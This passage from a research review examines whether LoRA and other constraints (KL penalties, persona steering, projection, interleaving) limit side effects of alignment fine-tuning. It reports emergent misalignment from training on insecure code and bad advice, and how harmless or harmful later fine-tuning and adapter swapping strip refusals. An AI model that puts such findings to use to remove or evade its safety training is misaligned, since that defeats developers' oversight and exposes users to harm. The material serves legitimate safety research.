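In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning had the lowest KL divergence and caused the least forgetting. KL divergence predicted forgetting much less well when comparing supervised training on the model's own correct answers with supervised training on a larger model's answers. In four of the six combinations, the kind of supervised training with the higher KL divergence caused less forgetting.

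Combining the tasks probably also weakened the correlation. After supervised training, KL divergence was about 800 to 1,250 on the arithmetic puzzles and at most 61 on the other tasks, but the puzzles did not cause correspondingly more forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to the balance between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Training on fresh answers from the current model mattered more. When they regenerated the supervised training answers at the start of each pass through the data, Qwen models forgot little or nothing and learned the target task about as well as with ordinary supervised training, or better.

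### What this implies for LoRA

Neither study compares LoRA ranks, so their implications for LoRA are inferences. If the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues found also holds for LoRA, low rank reduces forgetting only when it reduces how much the outputs change on the new task. LoRA and full fine-tuning would cause the same amount of forgetting at the same KL divergence, and a rank-1 update that changed the outputs a lot would cause a lot of forgetting. Some earlier results fit this account. Halving the learning rate greatly reduced forgetting in Mistral-7B at a fixed rank of 256, and a few oversized rank-1 edits ruined entire models.

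The weaker correlation means that rank could have a larger effect independent of KL divergence. In Chen and colleagues' Llama-3.2-1B runs, a model with a KL divergence of 52 lost 7 points on other tasks, while one with a KL divergence of 48 lost 29. Something besides KL divergence must explain that gap. Rank is one possible factor in general, but this study gives no evidence for it.

A ceiling on KL divergence can also block intended changes, because alignment fine-tuning is meant to change the model's outputs on the training prompts. If a model already refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, making it always refuse requires a reverse KL divergence of at least −log 0.6, or about 0.5, by the formula above. If it refuses only 1% of the time, the minimum is about 4.6. A ceiling of 1 would therefore allow the first change but block the second.

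KL divergence on harmful prompts also doesn't directly measure over-refusal, which happens on harmless prompts. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, for example, LoRA changed activations more than full fine-tuning did on jailbreaks but not on other prompts, so measuring only on jailbreaks could have made LoRA look riskier.

### Five defences against broad misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of alternatives to a rank limit in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. All of these runs used rank-32 LoRA, so the rank limit cannot explain differences between the defences.

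The KL penalty adds a term to the usual training loss:

L = L_task + λ KL(θ, θ₀),

where θ stands for the model in training, θ₀ for the original and λ for the strength of the penalty. The researchers computed it on the training examples, with λ = 0.1 in the main comparison.

The feature-distance penalty limits changes in the model's activations instead:

L = L_task + λ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖².

Here h collects the activations from every fifth layer, and λ was 1.

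Preventive steering adds a vector for an "evil" persona to the activations during training, without changing the loss. Because the vector already supplies the persona, the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training. In inoculation prompting, the developer tries to get the same effect by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.

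Interleaving mixes harmless examples into the training data, here an extra 5%. The researchers compared random examples with a selected set, which they scored by

(L_mis − L_orig) / (L_orig + ε).

L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models on an example, L_orig is the aligned model's loss, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. A high score means the misaligned models predict the example much less accurately than the aligned model does. The researchers also removed refusals from the selected set because refusals had made the models less coherent.

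Kaczér and colleagues judged each defence on four criteria: whether it prevents broad misalignment, keeps answers coherent, lets the model learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and lets it learn harmless tasks. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B over the four harmful datasets. The last column comes from separate training on arithmetic in which symbols have new meanings, for example addition and multiplication are swapped. All figures are percentages.

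| Defence | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Incoherent on unrelated questions | Misaligned on the training subject | Altered arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
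| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

Selected interleaving did best overall. It almost eliminated broad misalignment, and the models still learned what was in their training data. The KL penalty and preventive steering also prevented most broad misalignment and kept answers more coherent, but they weakened the narrow behaviour. The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any strength from 0.01 to 1, so it may have been too weak.

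Inoculation prompting worked much better on Qwen2.5-32B, where it reduced average broad misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%. Most of these scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

### What the defences cost

The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic. The model still got at most 1% of the problems right, the same as before training. On ordinary arithmetic it did better with the penalty than without it, so the training set-up worked. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents learning on tasks that require behaviour very different from the original model's.

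The original model also scored zero on a set of questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, yet it reached 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it, so starting from zero does not explain the failure on altered arithmetic. The difference may be that the answers to the Faroese questions appear in the passages given to the model, whereas altered arithmetic contradicts rules it has already learned well.

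The penalty's effect depends heavily on its strength, λ. On bad medical advice, a λ of 0.03 roughly halved broad misalignment, from 19.8% to 10.3%, without reducing narrow misalignment. Raising λ to 0.1 reduced broad misalignment to 1.6% but also cut narrow misalignment from 51.7% to 35.8%. On insecure code, a λ of 0.03 reduced broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and barely affected narrow misalignment.

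These weaker settings are better evidence that constraining updates can limit unintended behaviour change, because they reduced the side effect while the model learned the narrow task about as well. Comparisons of LoRA ranks on bad examples have not clearly shown this.

Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. Without a defence, training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With strong steering, accuracy fell to 38%. Reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reward, and a model steered towards an evil persona may produce too few. A KL penalty of 0.1 left accuracy at 88%, but a penalty of 1 reduced it to 61%. Interleaving and inoculation prompting did not harm accuracy.

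Extra computation is a minor concern for all of these methods. The KL penalty requires the original model's probabilities, which developers can get by running an extra pass with the adapter switched off. Adding 5% more examples makes training about 5% longer. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that selecting the examples would take about 0.7 GPU-hours for a project whose 100 training runs take 80 GPU-hours in total.

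### Combining limits

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) combined low rank with limits on both outputs and weights. They used LoRA to improve Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, at long programming tasks. Only the model's actions, such as tool calls, counted towards the training objective. A KL-style penalty kept its reasoning close to the original model's, and a fixed target limited how far the weights could move.

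Very small weight updates can be useful. The model's released weights differed from the originals by only about 0.003% of their overall size, but its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. Sandha and colleagues report that its general abilities did not suffer.

Such small updates mostly disappear when developers round the new weights to store them. In the 16-bit release, rounding removed about two thirds of the trained update's Frobenius norm. The remaining change also pointed in a rather different direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 to the trained update. The researchers therefore rounded the weights at every training step, so that the model trained with the weights it would have on release.

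Rounding affects rank limits too, because it acts on each weight separately and can turn a low-rank update into a sparse one of much higher rank. The change in the released weights can therefore exceed the rank limit set on the adapter.

### Forbidding a direction

A developer can also limit which directions an update uses, with the kind of projection that AlphaEdit applies. For a single protected direction v of length 1, the projection is

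P = I − vvᵀ.

The update ΔW then becomes ΔWP, which has no effect on an input along v.

A simplified version of the earlier example shows the benefit and drawback of limiting an update's direction. Let the input (1, 0) represent the harmless question about killing a computer process, and (0.8, 0.6) the question about murder. A rank-1 update that responds to the direction (0.6, 0.8) pushes the harmless question towards refusal by 0.6 and the murder question by 0.96. To protect the harmless question, the developer removes the first coordinate from the update's direction. This reduces the push on the harmless question to 0, but it also halves the push on the murder question, to 0.48.

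Training can restore the original push of 0.96 by doubling the remaining part of the update. The more similar the two inputs are, the more that part has to grow. If the murder question were (0.99, 0.14), the remaining part would have to grow more than eightfold, which would strengthen its effect on any other input with a nonzero second coordinate. Protecting one harmless request can therefore increase the side effects on others.

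Null-space methods such as AlphaEdit protect many inputs at once. GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, introduced, protects a model's refusals while a developer trains it on something else. It runs harmful prompts through the original model and collects the inputs X to each weight matrix. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero are directions that none of these inputs use. GuardSpace builds a projection P from them and trains

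W' + BAP,

where W' is the frozen part of the original matrix and BA is the adapter. As in AlphaEdit, the projected update has no effect on the collected inputs. The method also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

After training on school mathematics, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 3.6% with GuardSpace and 14.4% with AsFT, which penalises updates along harmful directions. Accuracy in mathematics was also slightly higher with GuardSpace, at 28% compared with 26%. Both methods used low-rank adapters, so how they handled update directions probably explains much of the difference.

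Collecting more prompts protects more behaviour but leaves fewer free directions. A matrix with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, so 4,096 independent tokens would leave none free. A developer would then have to treat weakly used directions as free, which would make the protection approximate.

SaLoRA, which Mingjie Li and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the projection to the adapter's output instead of its input. It keeps the adapter's added features perpendicular to those the original model uses for safety.

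Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning in 2025. They first identify directions in the model's activations that are linked to an unwanted concept. During training, they remove each such direction v by replacing every activation h with h − (h·v)v. Changes along v then have no effect on later layers, so they can't lower the training loss. The researchers stop applying the projection after training. Drake and Eberstadt note that the method reduced broad misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B.

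### Interventions on the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar projection on the general Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA while removing a single persona direction derived from misaligned answers. Broad misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction and 4.8% with no projection. The model wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, compared with 10.4% with the random direction, so the projection reduced broad misalignment more than the trained behaviour.

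In the same kind of run, describing the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise (inoculation) reduced broad misalignment from 4.8% to zero. The rate of insecure code also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so the model either learned less of the narrow behaviour or showed it less without the description. Each result comes from a single training run.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with full fine-tuning while subtracting the persona direction from its activations. The subtraction raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%, on average over three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

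Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the persona helps when it is a shortcut to learning insecure code, but can backfire when it is part of a more complex solution, as with medical advice. Their experiments do not isolate this explanation, because the two set-ups differ in model size, training method and data, and subtracting a fixed amount of a direction is different from projecting it out.

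A simple calculation shows why subtraction could backfire on its own. Suppose the training data favour a persona component of 3 in the activations.

- If the developer subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to produce 5 to compensate. Once the subtraction stops, the component is 5.
- If the developer adds 2, as in preventive steering, the weights need to produce only 1.
- If the developer projects the direction out, nothing the weights produce along it affects the loss, so they have no reason to produce any.

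This account fits the results from both studies. Kaczér and colleagues found that adding a persona vector while training on bad medical advice reduced misalignment in the 7B model from 19.8% to 0.2%. Drake and Eberstadt found that adding the persona while training on insecure code did not create broad misalignment, but their 7B model showed little of it anyway. A fairer test of their conclusion would be to project the persona out, rather than subtract it, while training on bad medical advice.

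### Does safety have its own directions?

Methods that protect a direction work best if safety and other behaviour use separate parts of the model. GuardSpace's success suggests that refusals and school mathematics are at least partly separate. The evidence for separation is much weaker when behaviours resemble each other. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes had closely related gradients throughout safety training, so protecting a direction for one group will often affect the other.

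These methods are also limited because, as noted earlier, there is no single misaligned direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice. Removing that model's own persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but removing the direction derived from insecure code did not help. Protecting against one kind of misalignment may therefore leave others untouched.

Estimates of the directions also vary, even when the training data is the same. Separate training runs on the same insecure code gave persona directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The method of comparison can affect the measured similarity more. The directions from financial and sports advice had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before a correction for patterns common to all activations, and 0.04 after it. An apparent overlap between safety directions may therefore come mostly from these common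 patterns rather than from anything related to safety.

### Keeping behaviour the same on chosen prompts

A developer can limit side effects without finding a safety direction, by penalising changes on prompts where the original model behaved well. Kaczér and colleagues tested a form of this. They used the original model to answer harmless prompts, then mixed those examples into the harmful training data.

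In effect, these examples add a KL penalty. The expected loss on answers from the original model is

−Σ π₀(y|x) log π(y|x) = KL(π₀‖π) + H(π₀),

where H(π₀), the entropy of the original model's answers, does not change during training. Lowering this loss therefore lowers the KL divergence, but on harmless prompts instead of the harmful training examples. The table compares the two approaches for Qwen2.5-32B, as average percentages over the four harmful datasets.

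| Defence | Misaligned on unrelated questions | Misaligned on the training subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty on the training examples | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Original model's answers to harmless prompts, 5% extra data | 5.1 | 42.9 |

Both approaches prevented most broad misalignment, but only the second let the model learn nearly all of the narrow behaviour. A good safeguard for alignment fine-tuning should work this way, allowing the target behaviour to change while preserving the rest. The harmless prompts differed from the questions in the misalignment test, so the protection extended beyond the training examples.

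In refusal training, the developer would need to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because ordinary prompts might not prevent over-refusal. Projection is a better choice when the inputs for the protected behaviour barely overlap with those for the target behaviour, because it can then guarantee that a layer's output for the protected inputs stays the same. A rank limit is easy to apply when the developer does not know what might go wrong, because it requires no choice of prompts or directions, but this also means it does not favour harmless changes over harmful ones.

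## Whether confined safety training is easier to undo

Further training can weaken or remove a model's safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Refusal taught with a low-rank update depends on few directions, which might make it easier to lose. No published study seems to have tested this directly by teaching the same refusals with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, matching the two models on safety, and then giving both the same later training. However, refusals taught without a rank limit also depend on few directions and are also easily weakened.

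Confined safety training might be easier to undo for three reasons. An adapter kept as a separate file can be detached. Safety behaviour that depends on few directions may disappear when those directions change. Later training on harmless data may erode safety without anyone intending it. The first claim is true by definition, but it follows from how the developer stores the update, not from its rank, and the other two need evidence.

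### Detaching an adapter

*Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (2024) notes that a developer can merge a LoRA adapter into the original weights before using the model. Until then, the safety training exists only in the adapter, so running the model without the adapter gives exactly the original behaviour. After merging, there is no separate adapter to remove.

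A developer could also store a full update as a separate file. A low-rank update is only more convenient to store this way, because its file is much smaller. If the original weights are public, anyone can use the model without the safety training, whichever method produced the update.

The ease of removing an adapter matters most when people exchange adapters. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) studied base models that had never learned to refuse, so whether the finished model refused depended only on the adapter. Across seven base models, those with adapters trained only on a professional subject answered 69.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4% when the adapters' training also included safety examples. Someone who swaps one adapter for another could therefore lose the safety training without noticing.

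Exactly cancelling a weight update takes a change of the same rank, so a rank-r safety update can be cancelled by changing only r directions per matrix. But a model can lose its refusals without an exact reversal, so how easily they are undone depends on how much of the update they rely on.

### How few directions carry refusal

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, measured this in models aligned without a rank limit. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on human preferences, using up to 65,600 examples. For each weight matrix, they then kept only the k strongest directions of the alignment update:

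W₀ + UₖUₖᵀΔW.

Here W₀ is the matrix before alignment, and the columns of Uₖ are the k strongest output directions of ΔW. The researchers looked for the smallest k at which the model handled 100 harmful requests as safely as the fully aligned model, to within one percentage point. That k was 6 for the Llama model trained on the most examples and 3 for the other models.

This can be consistent with Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finding that full safety updates have a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100, because stable rank describes the whole update, while refusal may depend on a small part of it. In the Llama model trained on the most examples, the ten strongest directions accounted for 0.387 of the update's Frobenius norm, averaged over the matrices. Squaring this gives about 15% of the squared norm. By the same calculation, the strongest 100 directions held 37% and the strongest 2,000 held 93%.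 The six directions that preserved refusal therefore held less than 15% of the squared norm, and the rest was spread over many directions.

These figures also fit the stable-rank measurement. If ten directions account for 15% of the squared norm, the strongest must account for at least 1.5%, so the stable rank is at most about 67. This bound is rough because it treats an average over matrices as if it described a single matrix.

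Refusal can therefore be concentrated in a few directions even when training doesn't force it to be. LoRA does not necessarily concentrate it further. Mou and colleagues found that their refusal adapters used every available direction, since they had as many sizeable singular values as the rank allowed at each rank from 4 to 20. They did not test how many of those directions were necessary for refusal.

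Perin and colleagues' test shows that the strongest directions are enough to produce refusal, but it doesn't rule out that the weaker ones could produce it too. If they could, a full update would have a backup that a low-rank update lacks, which would be a good reason to expect LoRA's refusals to be more fragile. However, Perin and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-rank changes were enough to disable refusal, so any such backup is probably small.

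### Strong directions may recover first

How easily later training reverses a change may also depend on which directions in the model's activations the change uses. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the activations along the few directions in which they already varied most. Later training on related material often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but much less along the others.

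Their simplified theory gives the share of the change reversed after T training steps as roughly

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is how much the activations vary along the direction and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Xiao and colleagues used this to make unlearning more durable by steering it towards the weaker directions. With one standard unlearning method, relearning brought accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions back to 55.8%, close to the original model's 57.6%. Steering alone lowered accuracy after relearning only to 52.0%, but combining it with an earlier technique that also avoids strong directions lowered accuracy to 31.6%.

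These are directions in the activations rather than in a weight update, so the result does not show that low rank makes a change easier to reverse. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, LoRA's refusal updates overlapped less with the strongest directions of the original weights than full updates did. If those directions resemble the ones in which the activations vary most, LoRA's refusals might even be harder to undo.

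### Measuring what later training does to the safety directions

Perin and colleagues also measured how prominent the safety directions remained after later training. For the alignment update alone, the measure is the share of the Frobenius norm that lies in the k strongest directions:

R_align = ‖UₖUₖᵀΔW_align‖ / ‖ΔW_align‖.

After later training, they add the new update ΔW_ft but keep the same directions:

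R_ft = ‖UₖUₖᵀ(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖.

A ratio R_ft/R_align close to 1 means the safety directions are about as prominent as before. The table gives the results for k = 10 after Llama-2-7B was trained on school mathematics. Before that training, none of the four models answered more than 1% of the harmful requests.

| Alignment examples | R_align | R_ft | Ratio | Harmful requests answered afterwards (%) |
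|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.431 | 0.170 | 0.39 | 53 |
| 32,800 | 0.406 | 0.182 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 45,000 | 0.471 | 0.219 | 0.46 | 36 |
| 65,600 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.56 | 15 |

Models with a higher ratio mostly kept more of their refusals. This is weak evidence that the ratio itself matters, because there were only four models and they also differed in how much alignment data they were trained on.

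The ratio can also fall without later training reversing the safety directions. If the new update is perpendicular to the alignment update and to those directions, the numerator of R_ft stays the same while the denominator grows. For example, such an update about 1.5 times as large as the alignment update would give a ratio of 0.56. A large new update is plausible because the mathematics training used a learning rate ten times that of the alignment training, so the lower ratio may mostly reflect the larger denominator.

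### Strengthening the leading directions

LoX makes refusals more durable without any further training, by adding an extra copy of the leading part of the alignment update:

W_LoX = W₀ + ΔW_align + γUₖUₖᵀΔW_align.

Perin and colleagues mostly used γ = 1.25, which makes the leading directions 2.25 times as strong and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. The table covers the Llama model trained on the most alignment data and shows the percentage of harmful requests it answered after different kinds of later training.

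| Later training | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 11 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32 | 9 |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52 | 7 |
| Openly harmful examples | 63 | 9 |

The model learned mathematics almost as well with LoX, scoring 36.5% compared with 37.1% without it. The paper's figures for the same mathematics run vary by a few points between tables, so small differences mean little.

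In other tests, LoX helped less or made the model easier to attack. After training on Alpaca, the Mistral model with the most alignment data answered 66% of harmful requests with LoX and 69% without it. In the Llama model with the least alignment data, LoX raised the average success rate of one attack from 69% to 81%. Even before any later training, LoX lowered the best-aligned Llama model's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5. Strengthening the whole update by the same factor instead lowered it to 1.53.

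A model strengthened in this way relies even more on the same six directions, but it kept more of its refusals in most tests. Relying on few directions therefore does not by itself make safety training fragile. The strength of the update along those directions matters too, and this could also favour LoRA, because Mou and colleagues found that its refusal updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning in most layers.

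### Erosion by harmless fine-tuning

Other recent experiments limit the rank of the later training instead of the safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples, after which neither model answered any harmful requests in the test. They then trained the models on harmless instructions from Alpaca, using full fine-tuning or rank-32 LoRA.

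| Model | Later training | Harmful requests answered after 100 examples | Harmful requests answered after 5,000 examples | MMLU accuracy after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 59.6 | 67.6 | 27.6 |
| | LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 67.5 | 57.6 | 48.5 |
| | LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 70.5 |

LoRA weakened safety training much less than full fine-tuning did, but it still weakened it, and the effect grew with more data. Full fine-tuning weakened safety training even when the examples were harmless and chosen because their gradients conflicted least with safety. After 100 such examples, every version of Llama answered more than half of the harmful requests.

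The comparison probably overstates LoRA's advantage. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 63.1% to 27.6%, barely above guessing, so it damaged the model's general abilities as well as its refusals. LoRA's learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that the best ratio was about ten. Guo and colleagues also did not match the two methods on how much they learned from the harmless data.

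The size of the erosion also varies between studies that use LoRA. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA training weakened the safety of every model it tested, even when the data contained nothing harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) instead found that the refusal rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 82% to 95%. When the later training data include openly harmful answers, limiting the rank of that training offers little protection. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that 72% to 79% of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded after such training with LoRA.

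*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) suggests one reason why LoRA's protection might vary. In its simplified network, LoRA forgets less of the first task than full fine-tuning only if the network's units have not yet specialised in that task. Once they have, LoRA reuses them for the new task and forgets just as much. It is unknown whether refusal training makes a language model specialise in this sense.

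Some of the disagreement may come from how safety is measured. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning could raise or lower measured safety, depending on the benchmark and the judge. Training on yes/no or multiple-choice questions can also leave a model unable to write coherent replies, which makes its safety scores hard to interpret.

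### Erased or overruled

A model that starts answering harmful requests may have lost what it learned in safety training, or something else may be overriding that training. Most of the evidence suggests overriding. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore full refusal after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000, which is probably fewer than the model would need to relearn refusal from scratch.

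Even without retraining, the safety-trained Llama model answered only 2.1% of harmful requests when it was made to begin each reply with an apology, down from 59.6%. This is weaker evidence, because almost any model tends to refuse after it has begun with an apology.

Guo and colleagues also measured the model's preference for refusing or complying at each layer. After harmless training, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew more. Replacing the final layer's output with that of the safe model restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. This is little evidence of where the fault lies, because after the final layer the model only turns that output into words.

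Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a similar pattern in the weights. They built a safety direction and two danger directions by training copies of a model on safe preferences or harmful answers. They then tracked Qwen3-8B's weights during LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights moved steadily along both danger directions but hardly at all along the safety direction, so training did not simply reverse the safety update.

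The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the first and fastest part of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A developer who checks safety only early in training could therefore miss most of the loss.

The near-zero movement along the safety direction should be interpreted with some caution, since unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning both for the harmless training and to build the danger directions, while the safety direction came from preference training. Some of the drift may therefore reflect that shared method rather than harmful content.

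### Restoring refusals afterwards

If safety training mostly survives fine-tuning, a developer may be able to restore refusals without repeating the safety training. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) take the difference between the weights of a safe and an unsafe version of a model. They keep only the part that lies in the main directions of the safe model's activations when it refuses, and add that part to the fine-tuned model.

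After LoRA training to sort news articles by topic, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The repair, which added back a small part of the safety update, raised refusals to 100% and lowered sorting accuracy from 86% to 85%. A method that added back the whole update raised refusals to 51% and lowered accuracy to 69%, so a small part worked better than all of it, as in LoX.

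The starting figure of 4% may exaggerate the loss of safety, because a model trained to reply with topic labels may neither refuse nor comply. The same model refused 49% of requests in another test. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing safety loss, uses several benchmarks because any one can be unreliable.

Zhou and colleagues report that the safety directions stay stable during fine-tuning and are separate from general ability. Arazzi and colleagues, by contrast, compared adapters trained with and without safety examples and found that the change that made an adapter safe differed by professional subject. The directions of these changes were nearly unrelated to one another, so no single correction could repair all the adapters.

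Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues restore refusals that an instruction-tuned model already had, while Arazzi and colleagues add refusals to base models that never had them. Adding them is harder to do with fixed directions because there is no earlier safe state to return to. Arazzi and colleagues instead trained a network to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 70% to 13% and preserved about 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge.

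### Repeated misalignment and realignment

Recovery can also look faster and more lasting than it is. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on financial advice in three phases, either bad, then good, then bad, or good, then bad, then good. The researchers ran both sequences with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and tested the model on ordinary questions along the way.

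When the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, about 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back. Most of this apparent rapid recovery disappeared when the answers had similar lengths, and bad advice could then misalign the model again. One possible reason is that longer answers give the model more text to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to much more training than 40 short ones.

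Results were similar at the two ranks in the original cycles, although the set-ups also differed in other ways. The experiment had no full fine-tuning run, so it cannot show whether low rank makes good behaviour easier to undo. It also provides little evidence about refusal, because the models' responses to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

### The missing comparison

The closest existing test is an experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues that trained models on six tasks in a row. Models trained with low-rank LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned models. Each model used the same method for every task, so the faster forgetting could mean that LoRA's first update was more fragile or that its later updates did more damage. The tasks were also text classification, not refusal.

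Mou and colleagues came close to testing whether confined safety training is easier to undo by teaching the same refusals with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. But they followed this only with more safety training, not with harmless training on other subjects. Guo and colleagues did use harmless later training, but varied only the method of that training.

Existing evidence does not clearly predict what a direct test would find. If the weaker directions of a full update provide a backup for refusals, refusals taught with LoRA should disappear sooner. If strength along the leading directions matters more, LoRA's larger and more concentrated updates could last longer. Either way, full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent safety training from being undone. One of Perin and colleagues' models, aligned without any rank limit, went from answering no harmful requests to answering about half of them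 after training on school mathematics.

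## How to test whether a constraint confines side effects

Many published comparisons of low-rank and full fine-tuning do not match the two methods on how much the model learns, tune one method better than the other, or rely on one or two training runs. The experiment below could avoid all three problems. It trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but the same design would also work for training in honesty or rule-following.

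### A claim that can fail

The claim that low-rank training "has fewer side effects" is hard to refute, because its supporters can usually find some rank, test or stopping point at which it holds. A testable version fixes all of these:

> When rank-16 LoRA and full fine-tuning both train a model to refuse 95% of held-out harmful requests, the LoRA model's refusal rate on harmless prompts is at least 5 percentage points lower.

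The five points represent the smallest benefit the researchers would consider worthwhile. Over-refusal is a good main outcome because the case for low rank looks weakest for that side effect. Losses of ability and changes in conduct can be secondary outcomes with their own thresholds.

Researchers should choose all the tests before training anything. Eight measures at five ranks give 40 comparisons with full fine-tuning, and at the usual 5% significance level about two of them would look significant even if rank had no effect. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, which compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on judging whether prompts are safe, recorded a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each analysis plan before starting the runs it covered, so that any later change to the plan would be visible.

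The researchers save checkpoints often, especially early in training, and compare methods at the first checkpoint that reaches 95% refusal on a validation set, so that each has learned the target behaviour about equally well. They then measure refusal and side effects on separate test prompts, because the first checkpoint to cross the threshold often does so partly by chance. The test should include unfamiliar requests and jailbreaks, since models that refuse familiar requests equally well can differ on these. If a method never reaches 95%, its low side effects don't count in its favour.

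Repeating a comparison doesn't correct for a difference in how much the models learned. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, the LoRA models forgot less, and the difference was statistically reliable over five runs (p = 0.002), but they had also learned less.

### Control arms

If the LoRA model refuses fewer harmless prompts, low rank is only one possible reason. Each control arm (a version of the training included for comparison) tests another.

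| Control arm | What follows if it does as well as rank-16 LoRA |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning for the usual length of time | LoRA has no benefit to explain |
| Full fine-tuning, stopped at 95% refusal | Stopping early is enough |
| Full fine-tuning with a limit on the update's norm or on KL divergence | Limiting the size of the change is enough |
| Training in a random subspace of equal size | Having fewer numbers to train is enough, whatever the rank |
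| Full update, cut to 16 directions after training | A low-rank result is enough, without a limit during training |

The experiment also needs LoRA runs at several ranks, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. If low rank limits side effects, then among runs that have learned the target task equally well, side effects should generally rise with rank, at least above the lowest rank that can learn the task.

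The random-subspace arm separates the effect of low rank from the effect of training few parameters. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, rank-16 LoRA trains 131,072 parameters. A random mask can free the same number of individual weights, an average of 32 per row, but the resulting update will almost always have a rank close to 4,096. This arm also tests sparsity, because it changes fewer than 1% of the weights, selected at random rather than for the task.

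For the truncated arm, the researchers compute the singular value decomposition of each matrix's full update after training and keep the 16 directions with the largest singular values. This usually weakens refusal as well, so they can either scale up the truncated update until refusal returns to 95% or start from a full update trained for longer.

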